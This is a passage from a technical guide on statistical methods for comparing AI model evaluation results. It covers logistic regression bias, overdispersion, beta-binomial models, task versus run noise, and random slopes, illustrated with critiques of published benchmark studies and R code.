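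The bias is easy to derive with one run per model per task. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks once each. Only Model B solves 30 of them, and only Model A solves 15. They both solve or both fail the other 55, which don't affect the estimate. On each of the remaining 45 tasks, one of the two runs succeeded, so the models' fitted success probabilities must sum to one. This puts the task's difficulty exactly halfway between the two models, giving Model B log-odds of success of +β/2 and Model A −β/2. Model B solved 30 of the 45 tasks, which is odds of 2, so β/2 = log 2 and the estimated odds ratio is 4.

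Conditional regression takes as given that exactly one model succeeded on each of these tasks. The odds that it was Model B are e^β, so the estimate of β is log 2 and the odds ratio is 2. *An Asymptotic Result of Conditional Logistic Regression Estimator* (2020) cites a proof that the ordinary estimate of β is exactly twice the conditional one in this design. The conditional estimate approaches the true β as the number of tasks grows, so the ordinary estimate approaches twice the true β.

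The bias also produces false positives. In this example, the ordinary likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.001, while the conditional one gives 0.02. These are the approximate effects for two models of similar ability and a large number of tasks:

| Runs per model per task | Exaggeration of the log odds ratio | False positives in a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 17% |
| 2 | 1.33 times | 9% |
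| 3 | 1.20 times | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.11 times | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.05 times | 5.6% |

Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, calls the problem illusory for most political science data, because Neyman and Scott's theory concerns a number of groups that grows without limit, while the number of countries or counties is fixed. That distinction doesn't help an evaluator with one run per cell, since the estimate is doubled however many tasks there are. Consistent with the table, Beck finds that the bias is small from about 20 observations per group, which for two models means ten runs each per task. Beck also finds conditional regression more accurate than ordinary regression, even when ordinary regression is nearly unbiased.

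The main drawback of conditional regression is that it can't give a difference in percentage points, but Beck offers a way to estimate one. The analyst first estimates the odds ratio by conditional regression, then fits the ordinary regression with the odds ratio held at that value, and uses the resulting task effects to predict success rates. In Beck's simulations, this method estimated average differences at least as well as a linear model did, and much better when groups were small.

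### When most cells are all or nothing

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, by William Lamberti, compares two ways of asking a model to correct a program. One is a plain list of changes, and the other attaches each comment to a line of code and quotes that line. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each format, for a total of 6,552 runs. These runs fall into 504 cells, one for each combination of model, task and format. In 81.9% of the cells, either all 13 runs were correct or none were.

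Lamberti concludes that this ruled out a logistic regression with random task effects. That is too strong in general, because random effects share a distribution that usually keeps their estimates finite, and Lamberti could also have used a penalty or prior. But Claude Opus was correct in all 468 runs under both formats, so no unpenalized logistic regression could estimate how the format affected its accuracy.

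Lamberti instead calculated the share of correct runs in each cell and took the difference between formats for each task. This leaves 36 differences per model, and cells at 0% or 100% cause no difficulty. A *sign-flip test* then checks the average difference. If the format makes no difference, each task's result is as likely to favour one format as the other. The p-value is the share of random sign changes that produce an average at least as large as the real one. (Treating each task as one observation also affects how far the result generalizes, as "Do the conclusions hold only for the tasks tested?" explains.)

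The quoted comments helped four of the five models that ran locally, by 9 to 31 percentage points. There was no test for Claude Opus, but it succeeded in all 468 runs in each format. If the runs were independent, this limits its average failure rate to about 0.8% in each format, so the format can't change its success rate by many percentage points on these tasks.

A follow-up experiment shows the method's weakness. Llama 3.1 was never correct in one format and correct in 8.5% of runs in another, so the odds ratio is infinite. The successes were spread over 9 of 18 tasks. Because all nine nonzero differences have the same sign, the sign-flip test gives p = 2/2⁹, or 0.004, before correction for multiple comparisons. A linear regression on the individual runs didn't find a significant difference, and Lamberti considers the evidence weak. The sign-flip test also needs enough tasks, since its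 smallest possible p-value is 0.03 with six tasks and 0.25 with the three in the worked example.

### Two tasks that every agent failed

Lovin and Wallsten (2025) tested six web-browsing AI agents in *From Simple to Impossible*, a Technology Policy Institute report. The agents had to download data on fibre broadband in Iowa. Tasks A and B asked for the latest file, Task C for every year's data, and Task D for several years' data and a simple analysis. Each agent attempted each task 25 times, except for one that was withdrawn before Task D. No agent ever completed Task C or D.

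To model complete success, Lovin and Wallsten fitted a logistic regression to only the 300 runs on Tasks A and B. This was reasonable, because the other two tasks could not have changed the odds ratios between agents. But the regression can't estimate how much harder Task C is, because that effect is infinite.

The regression table converts log-odds to percentage points incorrectly. It gives Claude 4 a lead of 89 points over Claude 3.5, but Claude 4 succeeded on 80% of attempts at the two tasks and Claude 3.5 on 10%, a lead of 70 points. It also lists an 8.6-point drop from vague instructions, but the average success rate fell by 6 points, from 52% to 46%. The published figures match the log-odds multiplied by about 0.25, the slope of the logistic curve near 50%. This approximation works only for small effects.

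To include Tasks C and D, a second regression changed the outcome to "any progress", which also counts partial success. This avoids separation but measures a different outcome, and the results depend on what counts as partial success. The results table lists every outcome on Task C as a failure, yet the text reports progress in 85% of the runs. That figure fits if downloading only the latest year counts as progress. By that standard, Task C is about 2 points below Task B, but the regression estimates that requiring several years lowers the progress rate by 24 points, so it's unclear how the runs were graded for the regression.

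The original counts are easier to interpret. An agent that fails all 25 attempts at Task C could still have a true success rate of up to 14%. The six agents together had no successes in 150 attempts, so their average success rate is at most about 2.4%.

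## What if the counts vary more than the model predicts?

The standard errors so far assume that a success count varies around its expected value only as much as the binomial distribution predicts. *Overdispersion* is more variation in the counts than the fitted regression predicts. Depending on its cause, it can make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow.

Suppose the six counts of the worked example had fallen in different places. The brackets give the counts that the additive regression expects:

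| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 (2.9) | 8 (4.3) | 4 (5.9) | 13 (13) |
| Model B | 6 (4.1) | 2 (5.7) | 9 (7.1) | 17 (17) |

Model B still leads by 13.3 points on average. But it leads by 50 points on Tasks 1 and 3 and trails by 60 on Task 2, so no single odds ratio can describe the difference between the models on all three tasks.

### Checking the fit

The *Pearson statistic* adds up the squared misses, each divided by the variance that the binomial distribution predicts:

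X² = Σ (y − np)²/[np(1 − p)]

If the regression is right, X² should be close to the residual degrees of freedom, which are the number of cells minus the number of estimated effects. Here there are 6 − 4 = 2 degrees of freedom, but X² is 17.4. The residual deviance should also be close to 2, but it is 18.4. Chance alone would produce values this large less than one time in 5,000.

Both statistics are unreliable when the counts are tiny. With one run per cell they can't detect overdispersion, because a single success or failure has variance p(1 − p) whatever process produced it. With three runs per cell and success rates near 50%, each cell adds about 1.3 to the deviance on average instead of 1, so a large evaluation can look overdispersed when it isn't. With ten runs per cell and a success rate of 1%, each cell adds only about 0.5 on average, which can hide real overdispersion. The Pearson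 statistic has the right average in both cases but is erratic. For example, one success in ten runs at a fitted rate of 1% adds 8.2 to it.

Simulation avoids relying on the chi-squared distribution. This code generates new counts from the fitted regression, refits it each time, and reports how often the simulated X² is at least as large as the real one:

```
pearson <- function(f) sum(residuals(f, type = "pearson")^2)
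n <- d$successes + d$failures

set.seed(1)
sim <- replicate(2000, {
  s <- d
  s$successes <- rbinom(nrow(d), n, fitted(fit))
  s$failures <- n - s$successes
  pearson(update(fit, data = s))
})
mean(sim >= pearson(fit))
```

### Why erratic runs aren't enough

Independent runs in a fixed cell always give a binomial count, even if each run draws its own success probability, so a model that behaves erratically from run to run does not by itself cause overdispersion.

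Suppose a provider serves two versions of a model, one that solves a task 80% of the time and one that solves it 40% of the time. If each request goes to a random version, every run has a 60% chance of success regardless of the others. Ten runs then give an ordinary binomial count with a variance of 2.4. If all ten requests go to the same randomly chosen version, the expected count is either 8 or 4, and the variance rises to 6.0. (Sending exactly five requests to each version would give 2.0, less than the binomial variance.)

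Extra variation has two possible causes. One is a *model-by-task interaction*, in which some models suit some tasks, so the additive equation predicts the wrong success rate for some cells. The other is that the runs in a cell share something, such as a seed, a prompt variant, a server version or a grader. Ten runs with the same random seed may be little more than ten copies of one run. Similarly, if an evaluator picks one paraphrase of the prompt for each cell, the results of the ten runs in that cell rise and fall together, whereas picking a new paraphrase for every run keeps them independent.

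### The cost of correlated runs

Let r be the correlation between two runs in the same cell. Each of the n runs contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the success count is therefore

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

With n = 10 and r = 0.1, the factor in square brackets is 1.9. Its square root is 1.38, so the standard error rises by 38%. In the original worked example, this would widen the interval for Model B's lead from between −7 and +34 points to between −15 and +42.

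This is also the variance of the *beta-binomial* distribution, in which each cell has a success rate drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a binomial count at that rate. Researchers often report its concentration, κ, instead of r. Since r = 1/(κ + 1), a small κ means a strong correlation.

When runs are correlated, adding more of them to the same cell soon adds little information. At a correlation of r = 0.1, ten runs carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred carry as much as 9.2, and no number of runs carries more than ten independent ones would. An ordinary 95% interval keeps shrinking as runs are added, so it contains the true rate only about 85% of the time with ten runs per cell, 45% with a hundred and 15% with a thousand. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns of this pattern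 when intervals ignore the choice of prompt, grader and temperature.

The r in this formula is easy to confuse with the *intraclass correlation* that some evaluators report. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools, and found intraclass correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. Those correlations measure the share of variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, which task effects already account for. Using 0.6 as r would wrongly multiply the standard error from ten runs by 2.5.

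A beta-binomial model does not imply that runs are correlated. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) assumes independent runs and leaves out task effects, so its beta distributions describe how success rates differ between tasks. This is useful for prediction. The paper's method used ten runs per task to estimate the chance that sixty runs would all succeed. Its average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for a calculation from each task's raw success rate.

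### Telling the two causes apart

In the rearranged example, Model A solved Task 2 in eight of ten runs, while the additive regression predicted 4.3 successes. Model A may be good at Task 2, or its runs may have shared a lucky seed or a lenient grader. One count per cell can't separate these explanations, because in both cases the cell's success rate differs from the predicted one. More runs in the same batch would only measure that rate more precisely.

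If a second batch, run on another day with new seeds, again gave seven or eight successes, that would point to a real strength. Two or three would suggest that the runs in the first batch shared something. To test this across the whole evaluation, the analyst records one row per cell and batch and replaces `model + task` with `model * task`, which gives every cell its own success rate. The Pearson statistic then measures only the differences between batches of the same cell. With 50 cells and two batches of ten runs, a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch would raise the statistic from about 50 to about 95, which is easy to detect. With the six cells of the worked example, it would rise from 6 to about 11, still below the 12.6 needed for significance.

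Comparing batches can only reveal influences that change between them. If a grader misjudges the same answer every time, its error will still look like a strength or weakness of the model.

Comparing complete passes over a benchmark can also reveal shared variation. In the fifty passes of Llama 3.1 8B over GSM8K described earlier, scores spanned 18.6 points, whereas independent runs should have spanned about 4. The model and the problems stayed the same, so an interaction can't explain the difference.

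Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, collected nearly ideal data for this question. They gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, for 6,930 runs in total. They report that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages, and suggest that busy servers may lower the quality of answers.

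The study's own figures, however, show that runs three months apart were close to independent for this model and this problem. Single runs had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent runs should have a variance of 0.0068. The published results imply a variance of 0.0069. With 693 batches, the correlation between runs in the same batch could be at most about 0.02. The reported rhythms are probably a product of multiple testing. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level each, so about four should pass by chance, and six passed.

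*Ask Again* (2026) looked for drift over shorter periods in lists of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Within a cell, the time between two answers had almost no correlation with their similarity (between −0.002 and 0.009). But most cells took only a few minutes to collect, so all the answers in a cell could still have shared the same server conditions. The model label that came with each answer changed within 101 of the 1,200 cells, nearly all of them from Gemini, so these labels are worth saving.

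Changes in daily scores need to be compared with run noise before they can be attributed to the server or the provider. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred everyday tests on many models once a day for two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, sometimes swapped places. They suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. But with a typical single-run variance of about 0.1, each daily score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so two models 1 point apart would swap places on about 40% of days. The two models with the largest fluctuations were also among the three that took only 4 of the 11 groups of tests, which makes their averages noisier. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. That is suggestive, but the dip also needs to be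 compared with run noise.

Checking for such changes can take just a few days. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one GPT-4.1 experiment over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable.

### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy makes a different assumption about where the extra variation comes from:

| Remedy | How it treats the extra variation | What it needs |
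|---|---|---|
| Model-by-task interaction | As real strengths and weaknesses | Independent runs |
| Quasi-binomial scaling | As noise, with one multiplier for every cell | Many cells |
| Beta-binomial model | As noise that grows with the runs per cell | Many cells |
| Standard errors clustered by batch | As noise if it changes between batches | Many recorded batches |

*Quasi-binomial* scaling does not change the estimates, but it multiplies every standard error by the square root of X² divided by its degrees of freedom. The R setting is `family = quasibinomial`. For the rearranged example, the multiplier is √(17.4/2), or about 3, which raises the standard error of Model B's average lead from 12.4 to 37 points.

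If the runs were independent and the models simply suit different tasks, that standard error is far too large. A regression with interactions gives the same lead of 13.3 points with a standard error of 10.4, as in the original example, because the same six success rates produce the same run noise. Even the additive regression's standard error of 12.4 is too large, because that regression replaces the real success rates with rates closer to 50%, where the binomial variance is higher. So overdispersion caused by an interaction doesn't make the interval for the average lead on these tasks too narrow.

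If the runs were correlated, the interaction regression is the one that misleads, because it treats shared luck as skill. It also estimates a separate effect for every cell, which uses up all the degrees of freedom when there is one count per cell and gives infinite estimates for cells at 0% or 100%. A compromise is to let the model effect vary only between types of task, such as maths and coding, by writing `model * type + task` in the formula. (R will print `NA` for one or more task effects, because the type effects make them redundant. This doesn't change the fit.)

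The beta-binomial model and quasi-binomial scaling usually give similar answers when every cell has the same number of runs, but they differ when the numbers are unequal. At r = 0.1, the beta-binomial multiplies the variance by 1.9 in a cell with 10 runs and by 4.9 in a cell with 40, so it gives large cells less extra weight than quasi-binomial scaling does. It also has a true likelihood, which allows likelihood-ratio tests. In R, the glmmTMB package fits it with the `betabinomial` family. But with only two models, the task effects absorb about half of the extra variation. The standard fit doesn't correct for this, so it tends to underestimate r.

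Another option is to give each cell its own random deviation in log-odds. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* (Harrison, 2015) uses simulations to compare this approach with the beta-binomial for ecological data. When each cell has only one count, neither approach can be used to distinguish a model's lasting strength on a task from a batch of runs that went well by chance.

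*Clustered standard errors* allow for any correlation between runs in the same batch and assume only that separate batches are independent. They work best when each batch is a complete pass, with every model attempting every task. The analyst can then calculate Model B's lead in each pass and get the standard error from the spread of those leads. A bad server day adds to that spread, but a lasting strength on one task doesn't, because it appears in every pass. Clustering by cell instead would count lasting strengths as noise too.

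The disadvantage is that ten passes give only ten leads, so the standard error is itself rough, and the 95% interval should use a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96. For most evaluations it's better to prevent the correlation by interleaving the models, spreading runs over several days, and drawing a new seed and prompt variant for each run. These steps make the binomial assumption much safer.

### What a model effect means once interactions exist

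With `model * task` in the formula, the effect that R prints for Model B is its log odds ratio on the reference task only. In the rearranged example, this is +2.60 if Task 1 is the reference and −2.77 if Task 2 is. Renaming the tasks could change which one is the reference, and so reverse the sign of the printed effect.

The emmeans command from earlier averages the log-odds over the three tasks instead. It gives an odds ratio of 2.25, with a standard error of 0.69 for its logarithm, and warns that the average may be misleading. The additive regression gives an odds ratio of 1.77 for the same counts. Both are far from the odds ratios on the individual tasks, which are 13.5, 1/16 and 13.5.

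A model effect is now an average over a particular mix of tasks. If half the tasks had resembled Task 2, Model B would have trailed by 5 points instead of leading by 13. The average is still the right number for someone who will use the models on that mix. Anyone else needs the separate gaps, at least by type of task. (Treating task effects and interactions as random draws from a population is a matter for "Do the conclusions hold only for the tasks tested?")

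### Overdispersion in published evaluations

Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted Rasch's equation to results from AIME 2025, a maths competition, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. On both, a beta-binomial fitted the results much better than a binomial. The rankings hardly changed (their correlation was at least 0.995), but Buran and Čadek conclude that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty.

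The equation has one ability per agent and one difficulty per task, so the concentration κ reflects both correlation between runs and an agent's strengths on particular tasks. The conclusion is right if the runs were correlated. But if most of the extra variation comes from strengths on particular tasks, ordinary intervals are adequate for comparing average scores on the same problems and too narrow only for claims about other problems.

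*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Čadek and Buran, 2026) tested 50 language models ten times each on 50 known software vulnerabilities, chosen because models found them on some runs and missed them on others. It estimated κ at about 6.8, which corresponds to r = 0.13 and a standard error 47% larger than the binomial one. Its equation gives each model three abilities instead of one, so it already allows for some interaction. The paper describes the ten runs as independent. If they are, the remaining overdispersion must come from strengths that the three abilities don't capture, rather than from correlated runs.

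*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten smaller models search for each of 95 vulnerabilities four times with an AI-written briefing on the code and four times without. It compared statistical models by *expected log predictive density*, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a fitted model assigns to counts left out of the fit. The beta-binomial scored 155 points higher than the binomial, with a standard error of 21. Across the 1,900 combinations of model, vulnerability and briefing condition, the beta-binomial gave the left-out counts probabilities about 8% higher on average.

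Simecek and colleagues say this confirms that repeated passes are correlated. It does show that the additive binomial model is wrong, but they fitted no general model-by-task interaction, so the comparison can't identify the cause. (They also describe κ backwards. A smaller κ means that passes on the same cell agree more, not less.)

Another of their results suggests that interactions explain at least part of the extra variation. They tried an equation in which some vulnerabilities separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, which is a limited kind of interaction. With binomial counts, it recovered 45 of the 155 points. Luck shared by four passes in one cell can't help predict the count in another cell, so this gain, if it isn't chance, comes from a real pattern that the additive equation misses. With the beta-binomial, the extra flexibility no longer helped.

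Four passes by the strongest model found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the top four models found 68 on average. If the additive equation holds and runs are independent, the strongest model has the best chance of finding each vulnerability, so replacing some of its passes with weaker models' passes should never raise the expected count. The mix could do better because the models tend to miss different vulnerabilities, or because one model's passes tend to repeat the same mistakes for some shared reason.

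The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES project recommends beta-binomial models for all evaluations of AI agents. The recommendation is based on 11,650 runs of four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten runs per task at each setting (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*). Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a binomial regression fits this two-peaked pattern poorly, and the beta-binomial predicted the data better.

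But two peaks aren't evidence of overdispersion, because a binomial regression with fixed task effects assumes nothing about how difficulty is distributed. It can give one task a success rate of 1% and the next 99%. Luettgau and colleagues describe their binomial regression as lacking a separate success rate for each task, although its equation includes a task effect. Both regressions lack a model-by-task interaction. If o1 always solves a task that o3-mini never solves, only the beta-binomial can accommodate that difference. A web page that was unavailable during one model's ten runs would produce the same counts.

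The study also uses this comparison as evidence that longer reasoning improves performance. The better-fitting regression has a reasoning effect and a beta-binomial distribution, while the null model has neither, so the difference in fit doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing beta-binomial regressions with and without reasoning effort would isolate it. The estimated effects are better evidence, and they show clear gains for o3-mini at every level of difficulty and for o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

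## Do the conclusions hold only for the tasks tested?

A regression with task fixed effects compares the models only on the tasks in the evaluation. Its standard errors account for variation between repeated runs, but not for variation from the choice of tasks.

Model B led by an average of 13.3 points, with a standard error of 10.4, in both the worked example and its rearranged version. But in the rearranged version Model B was far ahead on two tasks and far behind on the third, so we couldn't predict which model would win on a fourth.

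### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1964, when Coleman described it with a thought experiment about words. Herbert Clark made the problem famous in 1973, and Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell the thought experiment in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that nouns are easier. Another picks different words and finds that verbs are easier. Both results can be highly significant, and both would probably hold up if new people took the same tests, but they are true only of the chosen words. Extending them to nouns and verbs in general is a mistake that Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Testing more people on the same words doesn't help, and neither does running a model more times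 on the same tasks.

Ball and his co-authors looked for the same mistake in claims about GPT-4. They asked it to count how often a word appeared in a list made up of two words repeated in random order, using 500 new lists for each condition. They tried two wordings, with the question before or after the list, and also replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra".

| List length | Question first | Question after the list | Question first, other words |
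|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

The usual margin of error for the 89.0% is 2.7 points, but moving the question raised the score by 7.6 points. Every trial used a new random list of mangoes and peaches, so the margin accounts for differences between such lists, but not for changes to the question's wording or to the words listed. Ball and colleagues conclude that for a claim such as "GPT-4 can count", the usual margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty. The success rates are now out of date, but evaluators of newer models can still mistake the usual margin for the full uncertainty.

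Some psychologists thought the field had taken Clark's warning too far. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) replied in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the words in real experiments are seldom random samples, and that matching them between conditions removes much of the problem. Language model evaluations usually go further than matching by giving every model the same tasks, so task difficulty cancels in the comparison. But a task that suits one model better than the other still affects the result.

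An evaluator may care about exactly the tasks tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and an important unsolved problem. A company that wants to automate the same twelve weekly reports is in a similar position. But Wang thinks that for most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* likewise says that they almost never care about the particular items. The right analysis therefore depends on whether a claim is about the tested tasks or the ability behind them.

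### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which gives these two targets separate names. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. The average score estimates both, but each needs a different confidence interval.

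A common shortcut divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but a much too wide one for benchmark accuracy. The shortcut treats differences in question difficulty as noise, but those differences are constant on a fixed benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

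Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). They compared simple averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression like the ones above but with random effects for the questions. A *random effect* is a task or model effect that the regression treats as a draw from a population, and the regression estimates how spread out that population is. The two methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower.

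That extra precision depends on further assumptions. A standard mixed model assumes that question difficulties, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution. A benchmark with many questions that every model always solves doesn't fit that assumption well, so it's worth comparing the estimated difficulties with a normal distribution before relying on the narrower interval.

The estimated difficulties are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. The regression also separates variation between repeated runs from differences between questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. They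 answered each penguin question more consistently across runs, but their success rate varied more between questions.

For a model with an average success rate of μ, the run variance and the variance between questions must add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.14 when μ is 83%. A question set with less of one therefore has more of the other. Extra runs would make the estimate of a model's generalized accuracy more precise on both Formal Fallacies and Penguins in a Table, but they would help more on Formal Fallacies.

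### Task noise in a comparison

Suppose two models attempt T tasks, with n runs per cell. Model B's true lead differs from task to task, and the standard deviation of those true leads across the population of tasks is t. The measured lead on one task also contains run noise from both models. Each success rate has a variance of v/n on average, where v is again the average of p(1 − p), so the run noise in the difference has variance 2v/n. Averaging over T independent tasks divides the total by T:

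variance of the average lead = t²/T + 2v/(Tn)

With 15 tasks, a t of 20 points, a v of 0.11 and five runs per cell, the standard error is √(0.04/15 + 0.22/75), or 7.5 points. Unlimited runs would remove the second term, but the standard error would still be 5.2 points, and the minimum detectable difference would fall only from about 21 points to about 14.

Miller's power formula contains the same t², calculated from how much each model's success rate varies between tasks:

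t² = variance of A's rates + variance of B's rates − 2 × their covariance

If both models' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks and a correlation of 0.8, t is 19 points. If the models had attempted two separate samples of tasks, the covariance would be zero and the corresponding spread would be 42 points. Miller calls the reduction in noise from using the same tasks "free" because it takes no extra work to give them to both models.

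### More tasks or more runs?

Here are several ways to spend 75 runs per model, again with t at 20 points and v at 0.11, followed by two ways to spend 750:

| Tasks | Runs per cell | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 5.4 points | 12.8 points |
| 15 | 5 | 5.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 75 | 1 | 5.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 15 | 50 | 1.7 points | 5.4 points |
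| 150 | 5 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

Only the total number of runs matters for a claim about the tested tasks. If the claim extends to other tasks, spreading the same runs over more tasks is always better, as long as adding tasks requires no extra resources.

They seldom are, because someone has to write each task and check its grading. Suppose one new task costs as much as c runs by each model. A budget of B then pays for T = B/(c + n) tasks, and the variance is

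(t² + 2v/n)(c + n)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives only two terms that depend on n, t²n and 2vc/n. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = √(c × 2v/t²).

In the example, 2v/t² is 5.5. If a task costs as much as ten runs by each model, the best choice is about seven runs per cell. If it costs as much as a hundred, the best choice is about 23. If the tasks already exist, one run on each is best, although a few repeats are still worth making, because without them the evaluator can't tell t from v. (With one run per cell, the evaluator should avoid the ordinary fixed-effects logit, which doubles the log odds ratio.)

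In the earlier calculation for SWE-Bench-Verified, nine passes over 500 tasks gave 80% power to detect a 2-point difference on those tasks. By the same arithmetic, if t is 20 points, the power to detect a 2-point difference on software issues of this kind in general is 42%, and more passes could raise it to at most 61%. Reaching 80% would take about 1,260 tasks with nine runs each, or about 5,100 tasks with one run each, which is less than half as many runs in total.

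### How large are run noise and task noise in practice?

Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one run per question, run noise in a comparison was usually larger than task noise. For pairs of finished models on MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs (the ratio is 0.43 in the example above). For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-Bench-Verified, the ratio was about a sixth.

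If the ratio is one half, four runs per question reduce run noise to the level of task noise, while a ratio of one sixth requires 36 runs. Repeated runs on an existing benchmark can therefore add a lot of precision, even for a broad claim. In the SWE-Bench-Verified comparison, averaging the results of five successive training checkpoints raised the z-value from 1.7 to 3.5.

Wang's explanation is that models trained on similar data with similar methods find the same questions hard, so one model's lead over another varies little between questions. This need not hold when the evaluator compares two conditions instead of two models. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested data-engineering agents under two conditions. In the first, a model received a summary of the input files and had to answer in a single response. In the second, it had no summary but could open the files and run code. The advantage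 of the second condition ranged from −9 points on one task to +71 on another. An evaluator who assumed Wang's ratios for such a comparison would badly underestimate the task noise.

Miller warns that lowering the temperature to reduce run noise can turn it into task noise. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The run variance is then 1/6 and the task variance 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always solves the questions where its chance was above 50% and never the others. The run variance falls to zero, but the task variance rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, but extra runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and task noise was larger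 at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

To include task noise in the regression itself, the analyst replaces the fixed task effects with random ones. Many published analyses stop at a *random intercept*, which gives each task its own difficulty. In R, with the lme4 package:

`glmer(cbind(successes, failures) ~ model + (1 | task), family = binomial, data = d)`

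This isn't enough for a claim about other tasks. The intercept is the same for both models, so it cancels in the comparison just as a fixed effect does, and the standard error of the model effect still contains only run noise. The regression also needs a *random slope*, which lets the difference between the models vary from task to task:

logit(p) = intercept + model effect + aᵢ + bᵢ × (1 for Model B, 0 for Model A)

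Here aᵢ is the random intercept for task i and bᵢ is its random slope. In R, `(1 + model | task)` replaces `(1 | task)`. The spread of the bᵢ corresponds to t, but on the log-odds scale.

Leaving out the slope can produce many false positives. Suppose two models are equally good on average over all tasks of some kind, but the true lead on single tasks has a standard deviation of 20 points. An evaluator tests them on 15 tasks with v at 0.11, and uses a regression with only task intercepts, whether fixed or random. These are the approximate chances that a 5% test wrongly finds one model better in general:

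| Runs per cell | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 50 | 54% |

Extra runs make the problem worse because they shrink the reported standard error while the task noise stays the same. The last row matches an old result from psychology. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words and found that tests that allow for only one source of variation can, in extreme cases, have at least ten times the intended false-positive rate.

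If the evaluation also varies the prompt, the prompt's effect and its interaction with the model can differ between tasks. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, recommends a random slope for the highest-order combination of factors that vary within each unit. When every model attempts every task under every prompt, the random-effects term is `(model * condition | task)`, where `condition` is the prompt. Barr also notes that with a single observation per cell, the variance of the slopes can't be separated from random error, which is another reason to repeat some runs.

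Researchers disagree about how many slopes to include. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of foreign accents, describes a "maximal" approach, which includes as many as possible, and a "data-driven" approach, which keeps only those that significantly improve the fit. A regression with many slopes can lose power or fail to converge, as *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains. But a test on 15 tasks can easily miss a real spread of 20 points, so a non-significant slope is poor evidence that the lead is the same everywhere. For a claim about other tasks, it is safer to keep the slope for the comparison in question and drop less important ones.

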